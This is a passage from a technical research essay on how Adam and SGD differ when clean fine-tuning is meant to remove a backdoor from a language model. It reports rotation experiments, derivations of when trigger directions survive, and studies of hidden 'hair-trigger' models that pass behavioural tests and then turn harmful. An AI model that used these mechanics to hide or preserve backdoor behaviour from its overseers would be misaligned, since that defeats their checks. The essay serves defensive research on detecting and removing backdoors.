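The main experiment used a transformer with two layers and four heads per layer, which learned to add numbers modulo 47. It saw 40 per cent of all possible sums and trained for 1,500 steps. Singh compared the twins' logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities, on the sums that neither twin had seen. The distances below are relative to the average size of the two sets of logits:

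| Optimiser and twin | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 100 | Step 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, rotated | $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3.6 \times 10^{-3}$ | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Adam, noise | $2.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| SGD, rotated | $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Scalar-Adam, rotated | $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $4.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $4.3 \times 10^{-6}$ |
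| Muon, rotated | $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.023 | 0.85 |
| Muon, noise | $2.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.040 | 0.87 |

At step 1, Adam's rotated twins were about 10,000 times as far apart as its noise twins. By the end of training, the rotated twins' products $W_Q^\top W_K$ differed by 56 per cent on average. Rotating a head does not change that product, so training with Adam had given the twins different attention patterns. With SGD and Scalar-Adam, the rotated twins stayed about as close together as the noise twins.

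The Muon rows show why the control is necessary. Muon's rotated twins ended even further apart than Adam's, but so did its noise twins. Muon respects this symmetry, so the gap comes from numerical instability.

Singh repeated the test on networks with up to six layers, including one that predicted text character by character. In every configuration, Adam's rotated twins split at the first step, by 39 to 158 times as much as a noise twin whose perturbation was a hundred times stronger than usual. The final distances are harder to interpret. When Singh trained the six-layer arithmetic model to convergence with Scalar-Adam, the rotated twins ended 1.8 apart and the noise twins 1.7. On text, both of Scalar-Adam's pairs ended 0.44 apart, farther than Adam's rotated twins, which ended 0.36 to 0.37 apart. In a large enough network, a final difference between a model and its rotated copy therefore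 means little without noise twins for comparison, and the same would apply to a difference in backdoor rates.

After training with Adam, the equivalent rotated models were about equally accurate. For the small arithmetic model, accuracy on unseen sums differed between them by at most 0.23 percentage points. They fitted the training sums closely but got only about 40 per cent of the unseen sums right, so the large gap in logits appeared on inputs whose answers the training data had not determined. Clean fine-tuning data similarly does not determine how a backdoored model responds to its trigger, but this is only an analogy, since none of these models had a backdoor.

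### LoRA adapters

LoRA makes the split easy to calculate. Because $B$ starts at zero, the gradient for $A$ is also zero, and only $B$ moves at the first step. If $X$ is the gradient for $B$, Adam's first additions to the frozen weights in the two copies are

$$-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(X)\,A \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(XR)\,R^\top A$$

Both additions point roughly along SGD's direction, $-XA$, but deviate from it differently. Singh used rank 8, so each row of $X$ has eight entries. If the rows point in random directions, a row's vector of signs has an average cosine of about 0.82 with the row, which would put the two additions a relative distance of about 0.8 apart. Singh measured 0.79 on both tasks, modular addition and character-level text. With SGD, Scalar-Adam and Muon, the distance at this step was below $10^{-14}$.

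This 0.79 is far larger than the 0.0036 in the attention experiment because it covers only what training has added, while the attention figure compares the models' whole outputs, which one training step barely changes.

By the end of fine-tuning, the rotated adapters trained with Adam were 0.97 apart on modular addition and 0.28 apart on text. Adapters with different random starts ended 1.4 and 1.3 apart, respectively, so on text, rotation produced about a fifth of the distance that changing the random seed did. The rotated adapters' held-out losses stayed close, differing by at most 0.046 nats (the usual unit of a language model's loss) on modular addition and 0.0008 on text.

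Adam's result thus depends on the adapter's internal coordinates, which the random initialization of $A$ sets arbitrarily. The results of removing a backdoor with LoRA and Adam should vary somewhat with the starting matrix, and separating this variation from an effect of rotating the base model would require several seeds.

### Merging the twins and starting from a trained model

Two models can have quite different weights and still lie in the same region of low loss. To test for this, Singh rotated one twin's heads to match the other's as closely as possible, then averaged the twins' weights. The loss added by merging is the averaged model's held-out loss minus the twins' mean loss.

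For text models trained from scratch with Adam, merging rotated twins raised the loss by 0.052 nats. Merging noise twins did not raise it, so the rotation had an effect. The effect was small compared with that of merging two unrelated runs, which raised the loss by 1.72 nats.

Merging raised the loss less when the two models shared some early training. Singh trained one text model, copied it, rotated one copy and continued training both. With 100 shared steps, merging raised the loss by only 0.002 to 0.003 nats, and with 300 the merged model was slightly better than the two copies. Even then, the copies' final query-key products differed by 28 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for copies rotated before any training. Merging without raising the loss therefore does not mean that the copies learned the same thing.

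Singh also rotated the heads of the public GPT-2-small model, then fine-tuned the rotated model and an unrotated copy with Adam on Shakespeare's text for 500 steps. Training lowered the held-out loss from 4.58 to about 3.55 nats, and merging the two models did not raise it. With a learning rate ten times higher, the merged model's loss was 0.046 nats lower than the average of the two models' losses.

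This is the most relevant of Singh's transformer experiments to the hypothesis about backdoors, because developers fine-tune models that have already been trained extensively. It showed no sign that Adam takes a model and its rotated copy to regions separated by a barrier in the loss. The two models could still differ in ways that matter, since the merge cost measures only performance on ordinary text. GPT-2-small is tiny by current standards, and the other transformers were much smaller. Singh also rotated only the query and key weights, so these experiments did not test rotating the residual stream, which would also change the coordinates of the matrices that feed the neurons.

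### Does breaking the symmetry make the solution worse?

Singh used matrix sensing, a problem with a known answer, to test whether Adam's solutions are worse as well as different. The task is to recover a hidden 40 by 40 matrix $X^*$ of rank 3 from 462 random weighted sums of its 1,600 entries. Infinitely many matrices fit these measurements exactly, so which one training finds depends on the optimiser. When gradient descent starts from very small factors, it learns the strongest directions first and tends to find low-rank solutions, which suits this problem.

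Singh trained $U$ and $V$ until $UV^\top$ fitted the measurements, then computed the recovery error, $\lVert UV^\top - X^*\rVert / \lVert X^*\rVert$. Along with Adam and Scalar-Adam, Singh tested row-pooled Adam, which uses one gradient-size estimate for each row of $U$ and $V$. The rotation mixes entries within a row and preserves the row's length, so row-pooled Adam respects the symmetry but can still give different rows different step sizes.

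| Optimiser | Gradient-size estimates | Respects the symmetry | Recovery error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One per entry | No | 0.570 | 14.5 |
| Row-pooled Adam | One per row | Yes | 0.461 | 9.0 |
| Scalar-Adam | One for both factors | Yes | 0.201 | 5.4 |

Row pooling removed 0.109 of the 0.369 gap between Adam and Scalar-Adam. Singh concludes that about 30 per cent of the gap comes from breaking the symmetry and the rest from using unequal step sizes. The estimate is rough because it is based on three random seeds. The row-pooled errors also had a standard deviation of 0.106, nearly as large as the 0.109 improvement.

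Another of Singh's experiments complicates this reading. Singh ran Adam on twelve sensing problems, starting from the original factors and from four random rotations of them. The rotations changed the fitted matrix by 33 per cent on average, while signed permutations, which moved the starting weights just as far, left it unchanged apart from rounding error. Yet the mean recovery error did not clearly differ, at 0.544 without rotation and 0.537 with it. Singh points out that the random starting factors have no preferred direction, so no basis can be better than another on average. The 30 per cent therefore measures the harm of scaling entries separately in any basis. It is not evidence that an experimenter could improve or worsen Adam's typical result by rotating such a start.

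A random rotation might also leave average backdoor rates unchanged, but Singh's explanation for the equal averages relies on random weights, which a trained model no longer has. If the trained model's features line up with the standard basis, a random rotation could change the average as well.

An optimiser can also respect the symmetry and still find a poor solution. Singh built another optimiser that respects it, and its recovery error was 0.61, worse than Adam's. Signum, which breaks the symmetry because it uses only the signs of averaged gradients, recovered the hidden matrix almost perfectly when Singh gave it a long enough schedule.

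Singh found the same mixture on real data, using the optimisers to fill in missing entries of four hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths at every pixel. At equal training loss and the lowest learning rate in the main comparison, Adam's matrices differed from gradient descent's by 5 to 18 per cent, while Scalar-Adam's differed by at most 0.06 per cent. When each optimiser used its best learning rate, neither Adam nor gradient descent consistently predicted the missing entries better.

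### When a small rotation changes the learned function

In one constructed case, rotation changes the kind of solution Adam finds. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) studied a network with one hidden layer that sorts points in a plane into two classes. One class forms two clusters and the other forms a single cluster between them and to one side, so the best boundary bends. Vasudeva and colleagues had already shown that gradient descent learns a straight boundary on such data, while Adam learns a bent one closer to the best possible.

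DePavia and colleagues rotated the data by $\pi/32$, or about 5.6 degrees. Adam then learned a straight boundary that was worse than gradient descent's. Gradient descent's boundary rotated with the data.

They proved a version of this result for SignGD. For any nontrivial rotation, there is a data distribution on which SignGD learns a bent boundary before the rotation and the line $x_1 = -x_2$ after it. The line has this form because SignGD changes every weight by the same amount, unless its gradient is exactly zero. It therefore moves a neuron with two incoming weights along a diagonal, and the line is perpendicular to one of the diagonals.

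Rotating the data is equivalent to rotating part of the parameter space. If $W$ holds the hidden layer's weights and $R$ rotates each input $x$, then

$$W(Rx) = (WR)\,x$$

so the rotation mixes the weights leading into each neuron. This is the output-wise rotation that Maes and colleagues found harmless to the training speed of GPT-2. A rotation that barely affects speed can therefore still change what a network learns, at least in a network with two inputs and data chosen to produce the effect.

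To remedy this, DePavia and colleagues averaged the gradient's outer product, $\nabla L\,\nabla L^\top$, over many settings of the weights and ran Adam in the resulting matrix's eigenbasis. This basis rotates with the data, and Adam learned a bent boundary at every angle they tried. Their analysis extends to SOAP, which also computes its basis from gradients. Rotating a model before fine-tuning should therefore matter less with SOAP than with Adam, because SOAP can partly compensate for the rotation.

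### Equivalent models that even gradient descent separates

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that for nearly any network that passes a set of behavioural tests, there is another with exactly the same outputs that produces a chosen forbidden output after one training step on harmless data. Testing the two networks' outputs before the step therefore cannot tell them apart or reveal how they will behave after it.

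Their proof does not depend on Adam. They write a network's last linear layer as a product $W_2W_1$, freeze everything before it, and insert an invertible matrix $M$ and its inverse:

$$W_2' = W_2 M, \qquad W_1' = M^{-1}W_1$$

The product stays the same, but the gradients change. After one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ on a squared loss, the output on an input $x_0$ is

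$$f_+(x_0) = f(x_0) - \alpha\,(\bar x^\top x_0)\, W_2 S W_2^\top - \alpha\,\bar x^\top W_1^\top S^{-1} W_1 x_0 + \alpha^2 c$$

where $S = MM^\top$, $\bar x$ is the sum of the training inputs weighted by their errors, and $c$ does not depend on $M$. By stretching or shrinking one direction of the hidden layer, Bakman and colleagues can adjust $S$ until $f_+(x_0)$ equals whatever they want, provided the layer has at least two hidden units and certain quantities do not happen to cancel.

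If $M$ is a rotation, then $S = MM^\top = I$ and the formula gives the same result as for the original network. The construction therefore relies on stretching, which affects gradient descent, and does not use rotations, which affect Adam but not SGD.

Stretching the weights of the two-weight network $f(x) = w_2w_1x$ from $(1, 1)$ to $(100, 0.01)$ leaves its function unchanged. For a small learning rate, one step of gradient descent changes the output in proportion to $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, so the stretched network's output changes 5,000 times as much as the original's. Adam reduces this difference in this example but does not remove it. Its first step moves both weights by $\alpha$ and changes the output in proportion to $w_1 + w_2$, so the stretched network's output changes 50 times as much.

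The theorem is proved for gradient descent, and a matrix $M$ chosen for one optimiser would not generally produce the same output with another. Adam gives an adversary an additional option, because even a pure rotation changes Adam's next step. The proof does not address whether rotations alone could produce any chosen output. The result is a reason to use exact rotations in experiments on rotated models. If a transformation also stretches the weights, SGD will treat the two copies differently too and can no longer serve as a control.

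Bakman and colleagues also produced fragile language models, but by a different method. They trained Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to behave well before fine-tuning and badly after one gradient step on 32 harmless instruction-following examples. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the fragile Llama model responded safely 95 per cent of the time before the step and 8.5 per cent after it. The ordinary Llama model stayed at about 97 per cent. The fragile models are not exact equivalents of the originals, so a thorough enough test might tell them apart. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training creates such models.

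The choice of update data made a large difference. After one step on school mathematics problems, the fragile Llama model responded safely to 92 per cent of the requests. The harmful behaviour was still present after 200 steps on the original examples, with safe responses to 18.5 per cent of the requests.

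## Whether Adam aligns learned features with coordinates

Whether rotating a trained model changes what Adam typically learns may depend on whether training has aligned the model's features with individual coordinates. The residual stream is a good place to check because the architecture gives its coordinates almost no special role. Researchers have found alignment there, and several experiments suggest that Adam is a major cause. However, these studies measured a few very large coordinates on ordinary text, and a hidden behaviour may not follow the same pattern.

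### Outlier coordinates and kurtosis

Tim Dettmers had reported that a few residual stream coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues asked why these values appear in single coordinates, when a large feature should spread over many. In a typical layer of their model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once on a batch of about 131,000 tokens.

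Because the threshold of 6 is arbitrary, they also measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are. For one token's activation vector $x$, with $n$ entries and mean $\mu$,

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

Elhage and colleagues averaged the kurtosis of each activation vector's entries over many tokens and compared it with 3, the value for a normal distribution. The entries of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like independent draws from a normal distribution, up to a common scale. If every feature points in a random direction, an activation vector is a sum of such directions, so its entries should look normal too. The measured kurtosis was far above 3. When they applied a random rotation to the same activations, it fell to almost exactly 3.

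A kurtosis of 3 does not rule out alignment, because aligned features whose activations follow a normal distribution would also give 3. A high value shows that something is aligned, but not how much is aligned, because a single coordinate can produce it. If 1,279 coordinates hold normally distributed values with a standard deviation of 1 and one coordinate holds 20, the kurtosis is about 74.

### Normalisation and rounding

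LayerNorm was one possible cause of the heavy tails. When Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a simpler version that does not depend on the basis, the model performed just as well and the tails were, if anything, heavier.

Another possible cause of the alignment was floating-point rounding. Floating-point numbers lose precision when a program adds large and small values, so a model might benefit from keeping features of different sizes in different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues rotated the trained model, and its loss changed far less than it does between random seeds. That test covered only the forward pass, so they also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation each time a layer read from or wrote to the stream. Both trained about as well as the original.

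With a shared rotation, the rotations cancel whenever one layer reads what another wrote, so in exact arithmetic this is the original model with the stream's numbers stored in different coordinates. Kurtosis in those stored coordinates was almost exactly 3, but the heavy tails remained in the coordinates that the layers used for computation, so rounding in the stream cannot explain them. With independent rotations, the layers shared no coordinates and only small tails appeared. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the layers produce the outliers jointly, by working in the same basis.

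A function-preserving rotation of the stream may slow fine-tuning very little, since even the model with independent rotations trained about as well as the original. Maes and colleagues did measure a slowdown, but under other rotations.

Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally. They had reached it by elimination, as the strongest basis-dependent operation left on their list, and could not exclude some further mechanism.

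### Comparing Adam with SGD

Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. The SGD run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

Caples and Neuhaus call this conclusive evidence that Adam is the primary cause. The losses matched, so the SGD model's lack of outliers was not due to it having learned less. SGD ran for many more steps, but this confound probably strengthens their conclusion, because outliers grew during training with Adam and SGD had longer to produce them. A more serious problem is that Adam differs from SGD both in depending on the basis and in adjusting its overall step to the size of the gradient. Scalar-Adam would have separated the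 two effects. The comparison also used only one small architecture and a narrow dataset.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, provide a better control. Their optimiser, OrthoAdam, runs Adam on rotated gradients, as Maes and colleagues did, with a fixed random rotation for each parameter matrix. They trained GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters and compared kurtosis and perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better:

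| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (separate scaling, no momentum) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times longer | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times longer | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

OrthoAdam almost matched Adam's perplexity without producing outliers, so Adam's outliers are much more likely to come from the coordinates it uses than from its speed or its adjustment for gradient size.

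### What the architecture contributes

Every model in that table had two architectural changes. Its normalisation used a single scale for the whole vector, and its attention heads could give little or no weight to every token, which the standard softmax does not allow. Kurtosis under OrthoAdam rose from 3 to 188 when Kaul and colleagues put back LayerNorm, to 381 with a normalisation that learns a separate scale for each coordinate, and to 323 with the standard softmax.

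Normalisation can therefore help to produce outliers even when Adam works in other coordinates. When Elhage and colleagues removed LayerNorm but kept Adam, they showed that outliers can form without LayerNorm, but not that it has no effect. The role of softmax is harder to explain. Kaul and colleagues argue that a head with nothing useful to attend to puts its weight on the first token, the only one that all later tokens can attend to. That explains why the first token's activations are unusual, but not why their largest values fall on individual coordinates.

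He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, found that changing the architecture could remove most outliers even with AdamW. They removed the standard normalisation layers and compensated with smaller layer outputs and a limit on attention scores. At 7 billion parameters, kurtosis peaked below 10, compared with over 600 in a standard model with similar loss. Their kurtosis formula averages each coordinate over inputs first and has a minimum of 1, so these figures are not comparable with those above.

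He and colleagues also reduced outliers by changing only the optimiser. In a standard 125-million-parameter model, replacing AdamW with SOAP lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved perplexity. A larger $\epsilon$, which weakens Adam's separate scaling of each parameter, usually reduced outliers too. The researchers suggest that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalisation and this separate scaling.

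More recent work on model compression treats Adam's role as established. *S2D* (2026) argues from these earlier studies that the main directions in a model's weight matrices carry meaning, while their extreme magnitudes are mostly artefacts of AdamW. If so, outliers are evidence that Adam enlarges a few directions, but much weaker evidence of where the other features point.

### Whether the alignment would survive a switch to SGD

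A reader asked what would happen if someone trained a model with Adam and then continued with SGD. Caples guessed that the alignment would persist. SGD treats all directions alike, so nothing in it pushes features out of alignment. On this account, models trained with SGD from the start lack alignment only because random starting weights are very unlikely to have it.

This is a guess without experimental support, and drift could undermine it. Because SGD is equivariant, it has no built-in push towards or away from the axes, but features can still drift during training. Since nearly all directions are unaligned, drift would tend to weaken alignment. A short fine-tuning run with a small learning rate might leave alignment mostly intact, but a long one might not.

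If the guess is right, SGD and Adam both start fine-tuning from an aligned model, and SGD leaves the alignment in place. If it is wrong, a difference in backdoor rates between the two optimisers could partly reflect a loss of alignment during the SGD run.

### Directions that matter because of their content

A direction can also have a special role without lining up with a coordinate. A language model chooses its next token by comparing the final stream vector with one stored vector per token. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) used the chosen token's stored vector as a reference direction, removed that direction from the stream, and sorted the remaining directions by how much the stream varied along them between prompts.

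In eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, the directions that varied most formed a narrow group whose size did not grow with the width of the stream. Guda then scrambled different groups of directions in ten of the models as they generated text. Scrambling the group that varied most changed the first token for 64 per cent of prompts. Scrambling the next group left the output unchanged for five or six tokens on average, compared with about 23 for twelve random directions.

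In a post about these experiments, Guda describes this structure as wholly different from the fixed coordinates that Elhage and colleagues studied. The finding does not count against Adam's role, since Guda did not compare optimisers. But it means that finding a behaviour in a few important directions is not evidence of neuron alignment. A function-preserving rotation would rotate Guda's directions with the rest of the model but leave the coordinates that Adam uses unchanged.

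Guda finds that the reference direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the directions of greatest variation. This is less striking than it looks, because two random directions in a space this large would typically be about 89 degrees apart. Guda also acknowledges that the random-direction control is not clean.

### From outliers to hidden behaviours

Kaul and colleagues found that the same outlier coordinates stay large on almost every input, and suspect that they correspond to no meaningful feature. A backdoor is inactive on ordinary text, so it contributes little or nothing to the average kurtosis measured on such text. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that learned features line up with the outlier coordinates, but rarely used features might not. A backdoor that an attacker adds in a short fine-tuning run also has far fewer Adam steps to become aligned than features learned in the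 main training.

No published study appears to have measured neuron alignment directly in a backdoored language model, although researchers have located neurons that carry backdoors in classifiers. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. They searched for inputs that acted like the trigger, then compared each neuron's average activation on harmful requests with and without such an input. They also used harmless requests as a baseline, and weakened the neurons whose activation changed most. Across six models, weakening 0.1 per cent of neurons reduced the attack's success rate by over 95 per cent, while the models kept about 97 per cent of their normal performance.

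This suggests that the backdoors were fairly concentrated. If a trigger changed activations along a random direction, the 0.1 per cent of coordinates that changed most would account for only about 1.3 per cent of the change's squared size, and weakening them should do little. But a behaviour spread over many neurons can still fail if a few of them are essential. Many of the neurons are also next to a nonlinearity, which encourages concentration under any optimiser. To attribute the result to alignment with stream coordinates, an experimenter would have to repeat the selection in a rotated stream and find that weakening the same number of coordinates works less well.

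Other studies locate backdoors more coarsely. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied triggers that make a model switch language. Three to six of the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger were also among the ten most involved in choosing the output language. A head spans many coordinates, so this overlap doesn't show whether the backdoor aligns with individual neurons. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, traced backdoors mainly to early MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that contain its hidden neurons. They reproduced the mechanism with low-rank replacements built from the main directions of variation in those layers' activations. A few directions can therefore be enough to produce a backdoor, but they need not align with coordinates.

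Testing for alignment requires measuring something other than the backdoor rate. One option is to average the change in activations that a trigger causes, then compute the kurtosis of that average across coordinates. Comparison with matched clean models could show how much of the change comes from the trigger's ordinary meaning. Much of the material for this measurement already exists. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released roughly 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters and trained a matched clean model for every configuration.

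## What clean fine-tuning leaves unchanged under SGD and under Adam

Even if a backdoor does line up with a few weights or neurons, the alignment affects its survival only when clean fine-tuning treats aligned and unaligned behaviours differently. The update rules of SGD and Adam imply much about when this happens, but the derivation below assumes simple layers and idealised gradients, and nobody has confirmed its conclusions on a backdoored language model.

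### Directions that the clean data never use

Take a layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. For one training example, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_W L = \delta\, x^\top$$

where $\delta$ is the error vector that the rest of the network passes back to the layer. Every row of this gradient is a multiple of $x$. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, point out that the same relation holds for batches, for layers followed by a nonlinear function, and for convolutions, where patches of the image take the place of $x$.

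Now suppose that a trigger adds a vector $u$ to the layer's input, and that $u$ is orthogonal to every clean input. The layer's response to the trigger is $Wu$. One SGD step on clean examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ changes that response by

$$-\alpha \sum_i \delta_i\,(x_i^\top u) = 0$$

Under SGD, the response $Wu$ stays exactly the same for any training length and learning rate. Momentum adds up past gradients and gradient clipping multiplies the whole gradient by one number, so neither changes the result. Decoupled weight decay shrinks $Wu$, but by the same fraction as everything else. The result holds in any basis because SGD is rotation-equivariant. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Struggle with Large Convolution Kernels* (2026) proves, for convolution kernels, that clipping preserves this equivariance.

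Saha and colleagues used this geometry to stop networks from forgetting earlier tasks. Before training on a new task, they find the main directions of the old task's activations and remove those directions from each new gradient. A backdoor whose trigger is orthogonal to the clean data has the same protection without this step. Such backdoors may be common. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier work that identified orthogonality between backdoor and clean-task gradients as a key characteristic of backdoor attacks.

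The guarantee is weaker in a deep network. Earlier layers change during fine-tuning, so a trigger direction that starts out orthogonal to the clean activations may not remain so. Later layers can also change how they process $Wu$. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analysed this second effect in a two-layer linear network. Gradient descent did not change the first layer's response to directions absent from the training data, but the output layer adapted to the new features of the training data and then handled the old, unchanged features badly. On ten real datasets, fine-tuning the whole network gave on average 2 per cent higher accuracy on familiar data and 7 per cent lower accuracy on shifted data than training the last layer alone. Features of familiar examples changed more than features of shifted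 ones, as the theory predicts, but both changed. SGD can therefore weaken a backdoor even if the layer that detects the trigger responds to it exactly as before.

Strict orthogonality is also rare in a language model. A layer with 4,096 inputs has no unused direction left once the clean data have produced 4,096 linearly independent activation vectors. Each token produces one activation vector, so a few long documents could be enough. Under SGD, however, a direction that the clean data use only slightly is still partly protected. In a linear layer with a squared loss, SGD corrects an error along a principal direction of the inputs at a rate proportional to the inputs' mean square along that direction. If the clean inputs are 1 per cent as large along $u$ as along a typical direction, SGD changes the response to $u$ about 10,000 times more slowly.

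LoRA breaks the guarantee even under SGD. The first step changes only $B$, which adds $-\alpha\,\delta\,x^\top A^\top A$ to the frozen weights. This changes the response to the trigger in proportion to $x^\top A^\top A u$, which is generally not zero even when $x$ and $u$ are orthogonal, because a random $A$ with few rows does not preserve right angles. For a single clean input and a trigger of the same length, the response to the trigger typically changes by about $1/\sqrt r$ as much as the response to the clean input, or 35 per cent at rank $r = 8$. Averaging over varied clean inputs should reduce this fraction.

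### How Adam leaves the span

*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) studied linear classifiers with more weights than training examples, so that many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. Let $X$ hold one example per row and let $y$ hold the labels, each 1 or $-1$. SGD started from zero can only reach linear combinations of the rows of $X$, and it converges to the one perfect fit among them. Wilson and colleagues proved that on some datasets Adam instead converges to a multiple of $\mathrm{sign}(X^\top y)$. $X^\top y$ is a linear combination of the rows of $X$, but taking the sign of each entry usually gives a vector that is not.

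Wilson and colleagues constructed a dataset to show how much the choice between Adam and SGD can matter. One feature equals the label $y$, two features are always 1, and each of the others appears in a single example. Adam's solution gives all of these features weights of the same size, even those that appear only once. A new example shares only the first three features with the training set, so its score is proportional to $y + 2$. This is positive for both labels, so the classifier puts every new example in the positive class. SGD's solution makes no errors as long as the training set has more than one positive example for every three negative ones. The dataset is deliberately extreme, but the same mechanism applies to backdoors. Under Adam, a weight that rarely receives a gradient can end up moving as far as one that constantly receives a large gradient.

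For the layer with the trigger, let $N$ be the matrix of Adam's ratios $\hat m/(\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon)$. A step changes the response by $-\alpha N u$. Every clean gradient $G$ satisfies $Gu = 0$, but taking entrywise ratios generally destroys this cancellation. Apart from a few special directions, Adam guarantees $Nu = 0$ only if every weight that acts on the trigger has always had a gradient of exactly zero. The incoming weights of a ReLU neuron that stays silent on all clean data meet this condition. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) uses this fact to explain why fine-tuning alone can fail to remove a backdoor.

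The special directions follow from Adam's symmetries. Reflecting the layer's inputs along $u$, which reverses $u$ and leaves everything orthogonal to it in place, does not alter the clean data. It therefore does not alter their gradients either. If an optimiser treats all rotations and reflections alike, the reflection must leave its step unchanged too:

$$N\,(I - 2uu^\top) = N \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Nu = 0$$

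for a $u$ of length 1. This applies to SGD, Scalar-Adam and Muon. Adam respects only signed permutations, as Singh showed, so the argument works for Adam only when the reflection is a signed permutation. That requires $u$ to lie along one axis, or to have two nonzero entries of equal size.

SOAP should come closer to SGD than Adam does, because its basis separates the directions in which past gradients had components from those in which they had none. If the basis is some steps out of date, however, some of the update would fall along $u$.

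### Two weights and an angle

A model with two weights shows how suddenly Adam's protection disappears. The example uses sign descent, or SignGD, which is Adam without the averaging.

Let the model's output be $w \cdot x$. All clean inputs point in the direction $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, at an angle $\theta$ to the first axis, and the trigger points in the orthogonal direction $(-\sin\theta, \cos\theta)$. Before fine-tuning, the model outputs 1 on both clean inputs and the trigger. The target for clean inputs is 0, and the output on the trigger is the strength of the backdoor.

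SGD moves the weights straight along the clean direction until the error is gone, so the backdoor keeps a strength of 1 at every angle. Between 0° and 90°, both weights have gradients of the same sign, and sign descent lowers both by the same amount $s$. The clean error is gone when $s(\cos\theta + \sin\theta) = 1$. The remaining strength is

$$1 - \frac{\cos\theta - \sin\theta}{\cos\theta + \sin\theta} = \frac{2\tan\theta}{1+\tan\theta}$$

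At exactly 0°, the second weight has no gradient, so it doesn't change and the backdoor survives completely. The last column below shows the result if the clean error starts at $-1$ instead, so that fine-tuning has to raise the output.

| Angle $\theta$ | SGD | Sign descent | Sign descent, opposite clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1° | 1.0 | 0.03 | 1.97 |
| 20° | 1.0 | 0.53 | 1.47 |
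| 45° | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 70° | 1.0 | 1.47 | 0.53 |

Adam itself gives the same figures if it converges and $\epsilon$ is negligible. The gradients of the two weights have a constant ratio, so their running averages do too, and Adam moves both weights equally at every step.

The backdoor can lose most of its strength even when its trigger is nearly aligned with a coordinate axis. At 1°, the second weight's gradient is only 1/57 as large as the first's, but sign descent moves both weights equally far, and the backdoor loses 97 per cent of its strength. At 45°, its strength is unchanged because the trigger's two entries are equal in size, so the trigger lies along one of the special directions.

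The table also shows that the drift can strengthen or weaken a behaviour, depending on the sign of an unrelated error. If both signs are equally likely, the average strength stays at 1 and only the spread between runs grows. A backdoor rate near 100 per cent would hide this symmetry, because it can fall but hardly rise. An experimenter could avoid this by also measuring the probability the model assigns to the backdoor behaviour.

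Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a real model, in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*. They studied methods that reduce forgetting of old tasks by multiplying the gradient along certain directions by $1-p$, where $p$ is the protection strength. Adam then divides by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which has shrunk by the same factor. If the direction lies along an axis and $\epsilon$ is negligible, the two factors cancel and the protection vanishes for any $p$ below 1. It still works at $p = 1$, where the gradient is exactly zero, so there is a jump like the one between 0° and 1°.

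Hu, Yu and colleagues predicted that the effective learning rate in a protected direction would rise by a factor of $1/(1-p)$. Their measurements in a language model with 256 million parameters agreed to within 8 per cent for eight values of $p$. They then trained the model on eight kinds of text in turn and measured how much it forgot. The forgetting score was 12.6 without protection, 11.0 with the reduced gradient in both Adam's numerator and its denominator, and 9.1 with the reduced gradient in the numerator and the original gradient in the denominator. The reduction cancels exactly only along an axis, which may be why using the reduced gradient in both places still helped a little. These results show that Adam's denominator affects how much of an old behaviour survives new training, although the old behaviours here were ordinary language skills and the protected directions came from a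 deliberate intervention.

### A layer with 4,096 inputs

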